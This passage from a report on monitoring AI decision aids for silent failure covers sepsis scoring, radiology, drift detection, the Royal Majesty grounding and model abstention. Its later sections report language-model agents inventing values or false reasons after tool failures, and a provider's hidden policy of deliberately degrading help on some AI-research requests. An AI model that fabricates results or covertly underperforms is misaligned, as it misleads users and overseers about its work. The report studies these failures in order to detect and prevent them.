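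The last row uses the higher cancer rate in the old data, 1.7%, because that rate includes cancers found later. Even so, the service would not have its answer until four years after it started, and a smaller service would take longer. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes a silent run of another company's AI in South Birmingham. In eight months, readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer. With 78 cancers and a sensitivity of 0.91, the interval is plus or minus 6.4 percentage points.

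These figures are for measuring sensitivity once. To measure the change between two years with the same precision, a service needs twice as many cancers in each year, because both measurements contain chance error.

### Asking experts to check a sample

Experts can review cases without waiting for the final outcome. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that hospitals can't calculate sensitivity in real time and suggests comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's final report. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that manual comparison with past reports was fairly common. Ten participants did not monitor their AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage.

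Missed cases are hard to find in a random sample. Suppose a hospital scores 400 patients a day for sepsis, pages staff about 60 of them and misses two septic patients among the other 340. A doctor who reviews a random tenth of those 340 each day will find one missed patient every five days on average. If the number of misses doubles, the doctor will find two in five days on average, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

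Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on scores just below the threshold. They might check half of the patients who score between 0.40 and 0.60 and one in 20 of those who score lower. To estimate the total, they would count each miss in the first group as two and each miss in the second as 20. A few misses among the low scores could then change the estimate a lot, but leaving those patients out would hide the model's most confident mistakes.

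The expert also has to judge the case independently. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, asked four readers at each of two NHS trusts to accept or reject an AI's findings on chest X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Although the AI software did not change during the study, agreement with it rose at one trust and stayed stable at the other. The researchers suspect that readers at the first trust were growing more inclined to accept whatever the AI reported. A hospital that measured accuracy by agreement would have concluded that the AI was getting better. The study was small, and the company behind the monitoring platform took part in it. Reviewers can easily avoid the problem by recording their own opinion before they see the AI's.

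### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's own scores. They rely on the scores being calibrated, meaning that each score matches the real frequency of the outcome. If the sepsis model is well calibrated, about 70% of patients who score 0.70 have sepsis.

Suppose the model flags 100 patients with an average score of 0.70 and leaves 1,000 unflagged with an average score of 0.02. The expected number of septic patients is 70 in the first group and 20 in the second, so sensitivity can be estimated as 70 / (70 + 20), or 0.78, without waiting for diagnoses.

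Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers first adjust their confidence scores using older cases with known outcomes. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities. A *T* above 1 makes the model less confident, and engineers choose the value at which average confidence matches actual accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single *T* works badly when one outcome is rare, because models are often overconfident about the common outcome and underconfident about the rare one. The paper's tool, MOVAL, adjusts each outcome separately and combines several measures of confidence. In tests on six tasks, its estimation error was 43% lower than that of the best earlier methods for real-world classification, and less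 than half of theirs for outlining structures in images.

Li and colleagues focus on changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that *P*(*Y* | *X*) stays the same. If it doesn't, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a new infection raises the rate of sepsis among the 1,000 unflagged patients from 2% to 4% without changing their scores. The model now misses 40 patients with sepsis, so its true sensitivity falls to 70 / 110, or 0.64, but the estimate is still 0.78. Solozobov describes this as circular, because the estimate depends on calibration, which fails just when a hospital most needs a warning.

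### Using disagreement between models

A second model can check the first. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to look for bleeding in brain scans and compared them with a commercial product on 2,919 scans. The product was wrong on 592. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of these, but all five made the same mistake on the other 138 (23% of its errors), mostly on scans with very faint bleeds or with features that looked like blood.

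When bleeds are rare, the value of disagreement depends on which answer the product gave. When 5% of patients had bleeds, flagging doubtful "bleed" results improved accuracy by a relative 38%, and 0.14% of cases became false alarms. Flagging doubtful "no bleed" results improved accuracy by 0.41%, with 1.4% false alarms, because about 98% of the product's "no bleed" results were already correct.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement to monitor a whole batch of cases. Their method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), starts from the fact that many slightly different models can fit the same training data equally well. They tend to agree on familiar cases and diverge on unfamiliar ones, where the deployed model is more likely to be wrong. D3M has three steps:

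1. **Train.** Engineers build a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The average gives the prediction that users see, and random draws from the range give alternative predictions.
2. **Calibrate.** They take a batch of older cases that they did not use for training. For each set of random draws, they calculate the share of cases on which it disagrees with the main prediction, and they keep the highest share. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
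3. **Deploy.** They collect a batch of new cases, without outcomes, and calculate the highest disagreement in the same way. If it falls in the top α of the normal range, D3M raises an alert.

Suppose α is 5% and the highest disagreement was below 12% in 950 of 1,000 calibration batches. A new batch whose highest disagreement was 15% would trigger an alert. About one normal batch in 20 would also trigger an alert, so a hospital that checked a batch every day would get about 18 false alarms a year.

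Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of the method that searches all sufficiently accurate models for the one that disagrees most. If a shift is harmless, the false alarm rate is at most α plus a small amount that shrinks rapidly with more training data. If the shift is harmful, the method will probably detect it given enough cases, as long as the highest possible disagreement is greater on the new cases than on the old ones. When that condition fails, the chance of detection is roughly as low as the false alarm rate, however many cases the hospital collects. The condition is less likely to fail when the original model is more accurate.

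A "harmful" shift here means one that increases disagreement between accurate models, which is not quite the same as one that reduces accuracy. To connect the two, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the correct answer for any given case stays the same and that the probability of any event differs by at most κ between the old and new populations. They then require disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the models' error on the old data. No real shift can meet that requirement as written, because disagreement between two given models is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The proof therefore covers disagreement, and only experiments support the link to accuracy.

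Two of those experiments used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. In the first, the researchers trained a model on data from before 2018 and monitored it on later data in half-year batches. Its accuracy barely changed, and D3M gave few false alarms compared with other methods. In the second, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added older ones. Accuracy fell, and D3M detected it, but so did every other method they tried. D3M's detection rate also varied widely when batches were small. On a heart disease dataset, it detected the shift in 69% of trials with 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

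D3M might well miss the fault in the sepsis example. With the new blood analyser, the same reading now comes from a sicker patient, so the correct answer for a given set of readings has changed. But the readings still look normal, so the alternative models are unlikely to disagree.

Few monitoring methods have evidence from everyday use. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, but only nine of them included an evaluation in live production.

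### Trading delay against false alarms

Whatever a hospital measures, it has to decide how large a change should trigger an alert. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, suits small, lasting changes because it adds up evidence from day to day. If *x* is the day's count of missed patients, the running total *C* is

*C*(today) = max(0, *C*(yesterday) + *x* − *k*)

and the chart raises an alert when *C* exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* is usually about halfway between the normal count and the count that would cause concern. With two misses a day normally and four after a decline, *k* could be 3. If the next five days bring 4, 3, 5, 4 and 4 misses, the total goes 1, 1, 3, 4, 5. With *h* set at 4, the alert comes on the fifth day, although no single day looked alarming.

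A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but delays real ones. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (2022) describes the usual measure, average run length, which is the average time until the chart raises an alarm. A good chart has a long average run length when nothing has changed, because any alarm then is false, and a short one after a change.

*KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, illustrates the tradeoff between detecting shifts quickly and avoiding false alarms. It was tested on simulated shifts in models for 16 diseases, with 48 runs at each limit. With the lowest limit, the chart detected 41 shifts after an average of 1.5 time windows but raised 59 false alarms. Doubling the limit reduced false alarms to 11, but the chart detected 38 shifts and took 2.9 windows on average. That average excludes the shifts it never detected, so it understates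 how much the higher limit slows detection.

### Can the hospital meet its five-day limit?

The hospital that scores 400 patients a day has 20 septic patients a day and wants to act within five days if sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Suppose first that it learns every outcome immediately, including those of the patients the program missed. In five days it sees 100 septic patients. It would normally miss about 10 of them, and after the fall it would miss about 20. Chance makes the two ranges overlap, so the result depends on the number of misses that triggers an alert:

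| Misses in five days that trigger an alert | Chance of detecting the fall | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | 95% | 9 |
| 16 or more | 87% | 3 |
| 18 or more | 73% | Fewer than 1 |

The hospital can therefore barely meet its limit if it accepts a false alarm about every six weeks. But the table assumes that sensitivity falls on the first day of a five-day count and that staff respond at once. If the wards take a day to respond, the alert has to come within four days. To keep the chance of detection above 95%, the hospital would have to set the trigger at 10 misses in four days, which would cause about 25 false alarms a year.

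A slow decline is even harder to detect. If sensitivity falls by 0.001 a day, the limit is about 32 days, by which time there have been ten extra misses. The hospital would normally miss 64 of the 640 septic patients it sees in that period, give or take about eight, so ten extra misses are hard to tell from chance, even if every outcome is known immediately.

If outcomes arrive 30 days late, the hospital can't meet the limit by counting misses. After a sudden fall to 0.80, the program misses 60 extra patients before the first relevant outcome arrives, six times the tolerance. Five more days of data bring the total to 70. A better chart would not help during the first 30 days, because no outcomes from after the fall have arrived yet. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), which applies CUSUM charts to risk models, assumes immediate outcomes and leaves reporting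 delays to future work.

The hospital would need a faster signal, such as the number of pages the program sends. Suppose it normally sends 60 a day, and a fault that lowers every score cuts this to 50. Over five days the count falls from 300 to 250. That drop of 50 is nearly three times the normal random variation of about 17, so a chart would probably reveal it. But if the program fails to detect sepsis in a new group of patients, it might send only two fewer pages a day. The five-day count would then fall from 300 to 290, which is well within normal variation.

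### When treatment changes the outcome

Even complete and timely outcomes can give a false picture of a decision aid's performance, because the aid is supposed to change what happens to people. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can book an early follow-up appointment for those at high risk. If the appointment prevents a return to hospital, the model's correct warning counts as a false alarm.

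Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return without extra care. If all 100 get an appointment and the appointments prevent half of the returns, 20 patients return. The share of warnings that appear correct falls from 40% to 20%, although the model is as good as before.

The same effect can hide a real decline. Suppose the model gets worse, so that only 30 of the 100 flagged patients would return without extra care. Doctors lose confidence in it and stop booking appointments, so all 30 come back. The measured share of correct warnings rises from 20% to 30%, even though the share of flagged patients who would return without extra care has fallen from 40% to 30%.

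An alert can also affect whether anyone records the outcome. A paged doctor is likely to test for sepsis, while a missed patient may never get the diagnosis. Suppose 20 patients have sepsis in a day, and doctors diagnose all those the program flags but only half of those it misses. When true sensitivity is 0.90, the records include 18 flagged patients and one missed, for an apparent sensitivity of 0.95. When true sensitivity falls to 0.80, they include 16 flagged and two missed, for an apparent sensitivity of 0.89. The 10-point fall looks like a fall of six, and the program still appears to perform close to its original true sensitivity of 0.90.

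One remedy is to look only at patients who received standard care, but doctors may have given extra care to nearly everyone in the groups where the model has got worse. Another is to assign the extra care at random, so that patients who receive it are comparable to those who don't. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that intervenes on a set number of cases to check whether predictions are changing outcomes, and suggests repeating the test because the answer may change over time.

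Random assignment is reasonable for a follow-up appointment of uncertain value, but few hospitals would withhold sepsis alerts at random. They could run the program silently before launch, as the London screening services did, and record how it performs when nobody acts on its alerts. That gives a clean baseline but can't show how the program performs a year after launch. To measure later performance, a hospital could have doctors who haven't seen the scores review a random sample of patients, including some the program didn't flag.

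## Passing a failure on to the user instead of covering it

A chart showing a fall in a sepsis program's sensitivity doesn't help patients until someone tells the ward staff. In many systems, one component detects a failure within seconds but another substitutes plausible output, so the user sees a normal screen. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, this left the officers steering by estimated positions for about 33 hours without realising it.

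### The parted cable on Royal Majesty

Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to its GPS antenna separated at the connector within about an hour. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating each new position from the last one using the ship's compass and speed log. Those estimates did not allow for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. At 2225 the next day the ship ran onto a shoal off Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

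When the receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for one second, showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen, closed a switch meant for an external alarm, and changed a status flag in its data from valid to invalid. A status flag is a marker sent with data to show whether the data is valid and how it was obtained. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the officers' console, and the installer had not connected an alarm to the switch.

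The only remaining warning was the flag sent to the autopilot with each position, which the autopilot's software did not read because the two makers had made different assumptions. The industry's data standard had no mode code for dead reckoning, so the designers at Raytheon, which made the receiver, kept the label "GPS" and relied on the flag. The designers at STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a failed GPS would send empty fields or a position that stopped changing, but the estimated positions were complete and kept moving. Empty fields would have triggered the autopilot's existing warning to the officers, which highlighted on all its displays that it was using estimates.

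The autopilot also compared the receiver's position with its own estimate, and would have sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 m. But after the switch to dead reckoning, both figures came from the same compass and speed log:

receiver's position = last satellite position + distance run

autopilot's estimate = last satellite position + distance run

true position = last satellite position + distance run + drift

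The first two agree no matter how large the drift becomes. The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 hours, or roughly half a knot, so a comparison with its true position would have shown a difference of more than 200 m after about 13 minutes.

| Component | Information it held | What the officers got |
|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver | No satellite signal | A one-second chirp and small letters in the chart room |
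| Autopilot | Positions flagged as invalid | Nothing, because the software did not read the flag |
| Position comparison | Two estimates from the same instruments | No alarm |
| Main display | The estimated positions | A map showing the ship on its planned track |
| Loran-C, a radio receiver using stations on land | An independent position | A reading in the chart room that no software compared with the GPS |
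| Course printer | Courses of 197° and 000°, while the ship steered about 336° | A printout at the back of the bridge |

The officers could have found the error by comparing the GPS with Loran-C. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but took each position from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the display. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C at 1700 and 1800 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the real gap by then was about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two. Earlier satellite problems had usually made the position jump and set off the loud alarm, so the officers probably took its silence to mean that the GPS was working.

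NTSB put the officers' overreliance on automation first among the causes, but its remedies covered the equipment too. Besides the failure analysis described earlier, it called for:

- alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them
- an explicit mark in the data standard for positions obtained by dead reckoning
- bridge systems that check for invalid data, compare independent receivers and alert the crew to a failure or a large difference.

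It also concluded that the central console should have shown the status of critical equipment.

Reading the flag would have warned the officers at once. Near Bermuda, they expected the GPS and Loran-C positions to agree to within a mile. An alarm set to sound when the two differed by two miles would have gone off after about four hours, assuming a steady drift and a good Loran-C signal.

### A ferry whose alarms did sound

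The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025), based on a Swedish investigation, describes a passenger ferry that also lost its GPS position. This time several alarms sounded, as one officer was handing over the watch to another at 0200. The officer going off duty had seen the problem before and assumed, without checking, that his relief understood it. The alarms repeated on several systems over ten minutes and fell silent after the crew acknowledged them. The electronic chart (ECDIS) and one radar carried on by dead reckoning.

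At 0513 the ferry struck a shoal, slowed from 17 knots to 9, and vibrated strongly for about 20 seconds. The chief officer noticed that the other radar had no GPS signal, and the officer of the watch said it had been like that since the watch change. The master looked at the ECDIS, which showed the ship on its route. Eleven minutes later, the ferry grounded again and stopped, while the ECDIS showed it drifting in water 30 m deep. The crew learned their true position from a rescue coordinator ashore, who had looked up the ship's broadcast track. Heavy fuel oil leaked, and the salvage took 11 days.

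The NTSB asked for an alarm that sounds until someone silences it. Such an alarm ensures that somebody acts once, but on the ferry, silencing the alarm left the fault in place. Acknowledging an alarm should therefore stop only the sound. A notice that the position is an estimate should stay on the screen until the satellite position returns, so that the next officer also sees it.

The notice also has to appear where the officer is looking. One radar showed the position in a different colour with the words "Dead Reckoned", but the crew were relying on the ECDIS. Even a notice in the right place may not be enough, since two officers had discussed the missing signal and neither concluded that the position on the chart was a guess.

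### Why the flag has to survive every hand-over

Suppose a component receives a number and a flag showing whether the number is valid, but passes on only the number. Later components then cannot distinguish a valid reading of 1.4 from an invalid one unless they have a separate source of that information. A user can therefore rely on a status flag only if it survives every hand-over, including those between people. If a system has five hand-overs and each keeps the flag 95% of the time, the user gets it only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

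The sepsis program's broken laboratory link, described earlier, is a simple case with three components. The patient's last result for blood lactate, which often rises in sepsis, was 1.4 at six on Friday evening. The link fails at two on Saturday morning, and a nurse looks at the screen at eight.

| Component | What it sends if the second one drops the flag | What it sends if the flag survives |
|---|---|---|
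| 1. Laboratory link | 1.4, Friday 18:00, connection lost | 1.4, Friday 18:00, connection lost |
| 2. Patient record | 1.4 | 1.4, Friday 18:00, connection lost |
| 3. Score program | 0.45 | 0.45, with a notice that the blood result is 14 hours old |

If the patient's lactate has since risen to 4.2, a current score might be 0.68, above the alert threshold of 0.60. But the nurse sees 0.45, and no page goes out.

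Engineers who test the components separately may find nothing wrong. The first component reports the fault, the second copies the number correctly, and the third calculates the right score from the number it gets. Adding a warning to the score program won't help, because the program receives no information that would trigger it. The engineers need to disconnect the laboratory link in a test system and look at the nurse's screen.

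Two rules make such a chain safer. A component should treat a missing flag as "unknown" rather than "valid", because the component before it may have dropped the flag. And a calculated result should carry the worst status of any input that matters to it. If every input counted, a score with 40 inputs, each out of date 5% of the time, would carry a notice 87% of the time, and nurses would soon ignore it. To check whether an old input matters, the program can recalculate the score with the highest and lowest plausible values for that input. If both scores fall on the same side of 0.60, the old input doesn't affect the alert.

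### Stop, blank, mark or substitute

When an input or a model fails, designers have four main choices. A fallback is a source or method that a system switches to when its normal one fails.

| Choice | Sepsis program with old blood results | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | The whole program shuts down with an error message | Wrong advice is worse than none, and staff can take over at once | Patients whose data are fine lose their scores too |
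| **Blank the output** | Affected patients have no score, and the screen gives the reason | The program can't produce a usable score for them | Staff may read a blank as "no risk" |
| **Continue with a mark** | The score stays, with the age of the blood results beside it | The gap is short and the error grows slowly | Staff may overlook the mark |
| **Use a marked fallback** | A simpler score from pulse, temperature and breathing rate, under its own name | The fallback has independent inputs and known accuracy | Staff may trust it as much as the normal score |

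Royal Majesty's GPS receiver could fall back on dead reckoning, but the main display did not show when it had done so. The designers had good reason to include the fallback, because they developed the receiver in the mid-to-late 1980s, when the GPS satellite network was incomplete and officers commonly navigated by dead reckoning.

The case for keeping an aid running is strong. An officer halfway through a turn in a narrow channel may be in more danger if the chart goes blank than if the ship's position is slightly wrong. Most interruptions on Royal Majesty lasted only a few minutes. At half a knot, five minutes of drift puts the estimate out by about 80 m, which is far better than no position. The crew had even learned to change the autopilot's mode during these interruptions so they could keep using the radar map. A system that stopped at every lost signal would also give users a reason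 to disable the check.

But an aid can keep running without looking normal. The receiver could have sent the same estimates to a display that labelled them, and the officers would have lost nothing. The fallback also needs a time limit, because an estimate that is good for five minutes can be dangerous after a day. If the error grows at a rate *r* and the user can tolerate an error *E*, the limit is

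*T* = *E* / *r*

With a drift of half a knot, a ship in open water that can tolerate a position error of two miles has four hours before the error exceeds that limit, while a ship in a channel that can tolerate a tenth of a mile has 12 minutes. When the time runs out, the system should blank the position or require the officer to confirm it by other means. Nobody knows the drift exactly, so the designers should assume a high rate.

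Stopping a decision aid is safer when nobody is in the middle of a task that depends on it. For example, a program that ranks next week's clinic appointments can shut down overnight, and staff can use the previous day's list in the morning.

### Letting a model withhold doubtful answers

A learned model can also abstain, which means withholding an answer on individual cases it is likely to get wrong. Engineers usually set a confidence threshold, and any case that falls below it goes to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and the error rate is calculated only on those cases.

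Suppose a model that reads scans is wrong on 110 of 1,000 cases, and its errors are concentrated among the cases with low confidence:

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 110 | 100% | 11.0% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 68 | 90% | 7.6% |
| 0.85 | 750 | 35 | 75% | 4.7% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2.0% |

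At the highest threshold, doctors have to read 500 scans themselves, and the model would have been right on 400 of them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and how many scans the doctors have time to read. If the extra scans wait for a week, half the patients face a delay that the model's low error rate doesn't reflect.

Abstention works only as long as the model is less confident in the answers it is likely to get wrong. Suppose the hospital opens a cancer ward, and 100 of the 500 most confident cases now come from there. The model gets half of those wrong but is as confident as ever. With the threshold at 0.95, it now makes 58 errors in 500 answers (8 among the familiar patients and 50 among the new ones), or 11.6%. That is worse than its original error rate with no threshold. Coverage is still 50%, so a chart of how often the model abstains shows nothing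 unusual. The hospital still needs confirmed outcomes or expert reviews to find out whether the model's confidence has become unreliable.

### When an agent covers a failed tool

Language-model agents answer questions by calling other software, such as a database, and writing up what comes back. If the call fails, the agent can produce a fluent answer anyway. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made the tool fail every time. In 14.1% of cases, the model gave a value the tool hadn't supplied or a false reason for not giving one. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported "ok" and replaced the value with a note that it was redacted.

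Sethi and colleagues then required the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether it had retrieved a usable value. The overall rate fell to 0.87%. Other software can read this status flag before passing the answer on. The model made up a value in almost half of the answers that left the flag out, which supports treating a missing flag as "unknown".

Failures are harder to expose when the tool returns part of the data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks, in 2,100 runs with planned faults. One agent added up half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the true figure was 48,750. Agents stated wrong or unsupported results as fact in 38% of runs with partial data, and in 15% of runs where the system refused access. Having a second, stronger model check the agents' work reduced such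 answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data, because the agents' figures matched the rows they had received. In Sethi's test, by contrast, cut-off results caused few false answers, probably because the requested value was visibly missing.

A check can sometimes expose a plausible wrong number by asking the tool a related question. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied databases that ignore a misspelled filter without reporting an error. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 liver samples, 30 of them from women. An agent asks for liver samples from women, the database ignores the second condition, and the answer is 120. The check then asks for liver samples *not* from women. The two counts should add up to the number of liver samples:

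working filter: 30 + 90 = 120

ignored filter: 120 + 120 = 240, not 120

The researchers tested several ways of using this check on seven models, with faults that gave wrong counts:

| What the software did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Showed the model a warning | 70.1% |
| Showed a warning and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% |

A warning alone made little difference, although 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Permission to abstain helped a lot on average, but the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across individual models. Three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had a similar problem. Their answers were wrong 70.2% of the time without the check and 0.5% of the time when the software withheld failed counts.

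These results are a good reason to blank a value that has failed an exact check before a language model uses it. They don't show that people ignore marks as often as models do, since a nurse can telephone the laboratory and a model in this test could only answer or decline. With faults in a quarter of the tasks, the guarded agents answered 67% of all tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with about 24.6% without the check. But the other 33% went unanswered and only 25% had faults, so at least eight in every 100 tasks went unanswered when nothing was wrong with the tool.

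### Substitute models

A company that runs a language model may answer with a different model from the one the user chose. This fallback is deliberate, unlike the unannounced faults in hosted models described earlier. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive conversations in ChatGPT to another model. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's explanation that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. But a user who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask.

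OpenAI's later approach to some cybersecurity and biology requests is more open. In its programming tool Codex, users see a notice that a safety check is under way and can choose to retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI says this control will not switch models silently.

Anthropic went further than an unannounced switch with Claude Fable 5. Its policy was to make the model less effective on some requests about developing advanced language models, without notifying the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company apologised in June 2026 after an outcry and moved to a visible switch. Anthropic had argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can target fewer requests and rarely catches innocent ones. But a researcher caught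 by the hidden safeguard by mistake could not appeal, and might abandon a good idea because the model had deliberately given poor help with it.

Anthropic's apps now show users a notice when the model changes and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users can also turn off automatic switching, which makes the conversation pause instead. The default keeps the conversation going, while the setting is there for people who need a particular model.

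Organisations that build their own products on these models have to tell their users when a model refuses or is replaced. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes two ways their software could miss this. A refusal comes with a success code, so software that checks only for error codes will treat it as a normal answer. When a substitute model takes over, the response contains a block marking the change, but for about an hour afterwards the service may send questions straight to the substitute without that block. Software that checks only for the block would then label the first substitute answer and miss the rest. The software should instead read the name of the model that produced each answer and show it to the user.

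None of this helps if a provider lies about the model's name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could charge for a large model and answer with a smaller one. Customers then have to look for signs of the switch in the text. In tests for *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a measure of difference was 0.53 when a different model answered but only 0.04 when the same model ran with a slightly different randomness setting. Detection is harder if the provider replaces only a few answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses that case and aims to wrongly flag an honest provider at most 10% of the time. Such a test evaluates the service as a whole, so a customer who detects substitution may still not know which answers to recheck.

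## Writing a warning that changes what people do

Warning a nurse that an AI tool is failing helps patients only if the nurse then acts differently. In experiments, people using an unreliable AI often did not notice on their own when its performance declined, and general warnings changed their decisions very little.

### What people notice without a warning

People adapt slowly when an AI that has been helping them gets worse, even if they can see their own results. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess solved 30 puzzles with an AI's help. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned whether it was good. For half of the players, the AI suggested the best move 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles but only 20% of the time in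 the last ten. Its other suggestions were bad moves. The other 50 players, the control group, had the bad AI first.

Liu (2026) reanalysed the data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. In the group whose AI got worse, 69.6% of final moves were good in puzzles 11 to 20. The share fell to 20.8% in the next five puzzles and recovered only to 32.8% in the last five. The moves players chose before seeing the AI's suggestion showed no comparable fall, so harder puzzles don't explain the result. Of the 48 players who started with an adequate score, only four got back to 90% of that score.

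Bad advice explains only part of the fall. A player who ignored the AI from puzzle 21 onwards would still have lost the benefit of its good suggestions, so a warning could have prevented only the harm from the bad ones.

Players may also have blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes. *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, which draws on the same chess study, reports that poor AI performance lowered people's confidence in themselves, and that this self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. Someone who blames their own judgment may rely more heavily on a failing AI.

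Even clear feedback on a single decision often doesn't change people's opinion of an AI. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how often it would be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3% of cases, though some people may have changed their minds by too little to report. Estimates were more likely to change when the result was more surprising.

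Outside an experiment, people may never learn whether the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much that matters. In one experiment, students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that students had been 95% sure of on average. The researchers also randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer in the fifth.

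| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| **Students learned the correct answers** | 67% | 21% |
| **Students did not learn them** | 38% | 48% |

Students who knew that the assistant had been wrong four times mostly resisted it. Without feedback, almost half abandoned a correct answer to follow an assistant that had never been right, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The 67% also matters for silent degradation, because a decision aid that has just started to go wrong still has a good record.

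Language models give few other clues that their accuracy has fallen. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that as accuracy fell in long conversations, the models' replies became more alike but stayed coherent.

Experienced professionals can miss a failure too, even when the evidence is on the screen. Pipchenko, Burenkov and colleagues, in *Identification of Weak Links in the ECDIS* (2021), put 105 ships' officers in a simulator and had them take a 236 m car carrier through the Singapore Strait in daylight. The officers had spent an average of almost 22 years at sea. Within several minutes, the instructors cut off both satellite receivers without warning, so the ship's position, course and speed over the ground disappeared from the display. The radar still worked, and the electronic chart could estimate the position by dead reckoning.

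Most of the officers (88%) did not notice the loss until the last moment. On the first attempt, 12 got through safely, 89 passed too close to a ship or hazard, three ran aground and one hit another ship. The 93 who failed tried again, and 81 passed. Ten of the remaining 12 passed on the third attempt.

The second attempt gives only a rough idea of what a clear warning might achieve. The officers knew by then what would fail, but they had also practised in the same strait, and no group had received a warning on the first attempt. Most evidently could navigate without satellites but hadn't realised that they needed to.

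Users also report declines that haven't happened. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed language models and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on models whose versions had not changed. For 14 pairs of models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Voters' preferences between the two models in a pair showed no trend in 2024. So a hospital can't conclude that a program has got worse just because staff complain about it more. It might learn more by showing staff old and new outputs for similar patients, without dates, and asking which are better.

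### What general warnings did

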